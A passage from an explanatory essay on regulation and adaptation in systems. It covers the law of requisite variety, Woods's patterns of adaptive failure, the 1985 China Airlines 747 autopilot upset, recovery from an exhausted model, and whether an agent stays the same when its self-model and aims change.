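### Too few responses

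A system can have an accurate model of what is happening and still lack a suitable response. Suppose a robot has a round tray with 12 numbered stops. A part can arrive at any stop, and the robot can turn the tray forward by zero, one or two stops. It would like to bring every part to stop 12, but the best it can do is to gather the parts at four places:

| Part arrives at stop | Robot turns the tray by | Part ends at stop |
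|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 1 or 0 | 3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 2, 1 or 0 | 6 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 2, 1 or 0 | 9 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | 2, 1 or 0 | 12 |

No choice of turns can reduce the 12 starting stops to fewer than four final ones. The same turn always takes parts from different stops to different places, so at most three starting stops, one for each turn, can lead to the same final stop.

This is an instance of the law of requisite variety, which Ashby stated years before he and Conant published the good regulator theorem. If no response sends two disturbances to the same outcome, then:

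number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With V for the logarithm of each number, the law becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

For the tray, log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, which is four outcomes. To bring every part to stop 12, the robot would need 12 different turns.

The condition about responses matters because a single response sometimes works in every case. If engineers added a catch that stopped the tray whenever a part reached stop 12, the response "keep turning" would work for every part. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without requiring a different response to each. On Thobani's sloped green, one putter angle works wherever the hole is.

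Better data about the part would not help the robot that can make only three turns, because its model already records exactly where the part is. But a model with too few states can also leave a system with too few responses. Suppose the robot could make all 12 turns, but its model recorded only which third of the tray the part was on. If it chose its turn from that record alone, it could use only three of the turns, and the parts would again end up in at least four places.

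### Using up the capacity to adapt

The law of requisite variety covers all the responses a system has, but a system that is already busy has fewer to spare. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls a system saturated when its responses to current demands have used up its room for manoeuvre. The risk of saturation depends on how much room is left compared with what current and upcoming demands will need. A brittle system collapses when events push it past its limits, while one with "graceful extensibility" can stretch beyond them by drawing on new resources and ways of working.

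Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three patterns. In the first, decompensation, a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. In the second, its parts work at cross-purposes, like the divisions of the furniture company. In the third, it keeps relying on what worked in the past, as with a stale model. These patterns describe what systems do, so a system can decompensate even if its model is accurate.

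An airliner's autopilot shows how a limited set of responses can contribute to a sudden loss of control. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its outer right engine lost power. The unequal thrust tended to turn and roll the plane to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only control surfaces on the wings. It could move them only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 22 degrees, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

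The plane slowed, and the first officer noticed that it was banking slightly to the right. The captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The plane rolled further, went into a dive and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

Successful regulation can hide how close a system is to its limits. The better an autopilot is, the less passengers can tell about how gusty the air is. A pilot who checks only whether the wings are level may also see no problem until the autopilot has almost no control range left. The position of the control wheel is a better warning, because it shows how much of that range is in use.

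The plane and its crew together still had a response that the autopilot lacked, because the pilots could have corrected the turn with the rudder. Neither pilot used it. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reports that they wrongly believed the autopilot was controlling it. When their instruments correctly showed the plane in a steep bank, they thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably become disoriented, and that the main cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments. He regained control after the plane came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon.

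### What recovery takes

Evidence can show that a model is exhausted without showing what should replace it. After 1,000 boxes, the robot with the new pads will have held about 500, but its two hypotheses predict about 750 and 250. The result is about 18 standard deviations from either prediction, so a simple check of the total would show that both hypotheses are wrong. Adding the hypothesis that the pads hold half the boxes would solve the problem.

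The machine with the hidden number is harder to repair. The number may have changed or the sensor may have been wrong, and both explanations fit the readings. An engineer could give the machine a new model in which the sensor is wrong one time in ten. If the three numbers start out equally likely, they are equally likely again after a reading of "odd" followed by "even". This removes the contradiction, but if the number did change, the machine will now attribute the conflicting readings to a sensor error.

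Sometimes a model needs a new variable. The robot arm with the snapped forearm, for example, needs a way to represent where the break is.

The new material may come from inside the system. If the factory robot's controller includes a program that can add a "magnet" entry to its record, the old record is exhausted but the controller as a whole is not. We therefore have to say which part of a system is exhausted. If the controller has no such program, somebody else has to add the entry.

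A shortage of responses may also require outside help. *Adapting to a crunch* (2021) applies Woods's ideas to hospitals that were running out of N95 face masks in March 2020. Such a system must deploy, mobilise or generate more capacity. For masks, that could mean opening a stockpile, getting supplies from elsewhere or making more. Even a perfect inventory would not protect a hospital's staff once the masks ran out.

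Some changes that look like recovery from exhaustion only correct an outdated rule. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods describes clinicians treating the first COVID-19 patients. Existing guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, and clinicians had to reconsider whether to put patients on ventilators quickly. They could already choose to wait, so they needed a better rule for choosing between the treatments they had.

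### Is it still the same agent?

An agent that adds new possibilities to its model may face decisions its earlier self could not have planned for. *Embedded Agency* raises this as a difficulty for updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. This makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. *Embedded Agency* also compares learning over time to building a more intelligent successor. In both cases, the earlier agent wants the later one to respect its goals but cannot predict everything the later one will do.

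Even so, an agent can remain the same when its self-model is replaced. On the 2009 account, an organism is an individual because its processes maintain one another, not because it has a self-model. A surgeon who loses a hand may have to rebuild much of her self-model, including her beliefs about which jobs she can do. If she becomes a teacher because she still wants to help patients, she is pursuing the same aim as before. That is also the kind of continuity that matters to Korsgaard.

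An aim that depends on the old model is harder to preserve. Suppose the factory robot has an instruction to keep its gripper clean, and its new model contains a magnet but no gripper. The robot could clean the magnet instead, or treat the instruction as obsolete. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. It notes that people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes radically, because they value things like friends and homes, which they don't define in terms of particles. Similarly, an instruction to keep "the tool" clean would survive the change to a magnet.

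If the robot's old aims carry over like this, it seems reasonable to say that the same system now has a better model. If engineers give it a new model and unrelated aims at the same time, still having the same arm is a much weaker reason to call it the same agent. There may be no exact point between these cases where one agent ends and another begins. For example, an engineer could change the robot's aims one at a time over several years, adding a new variable to its model with each change.
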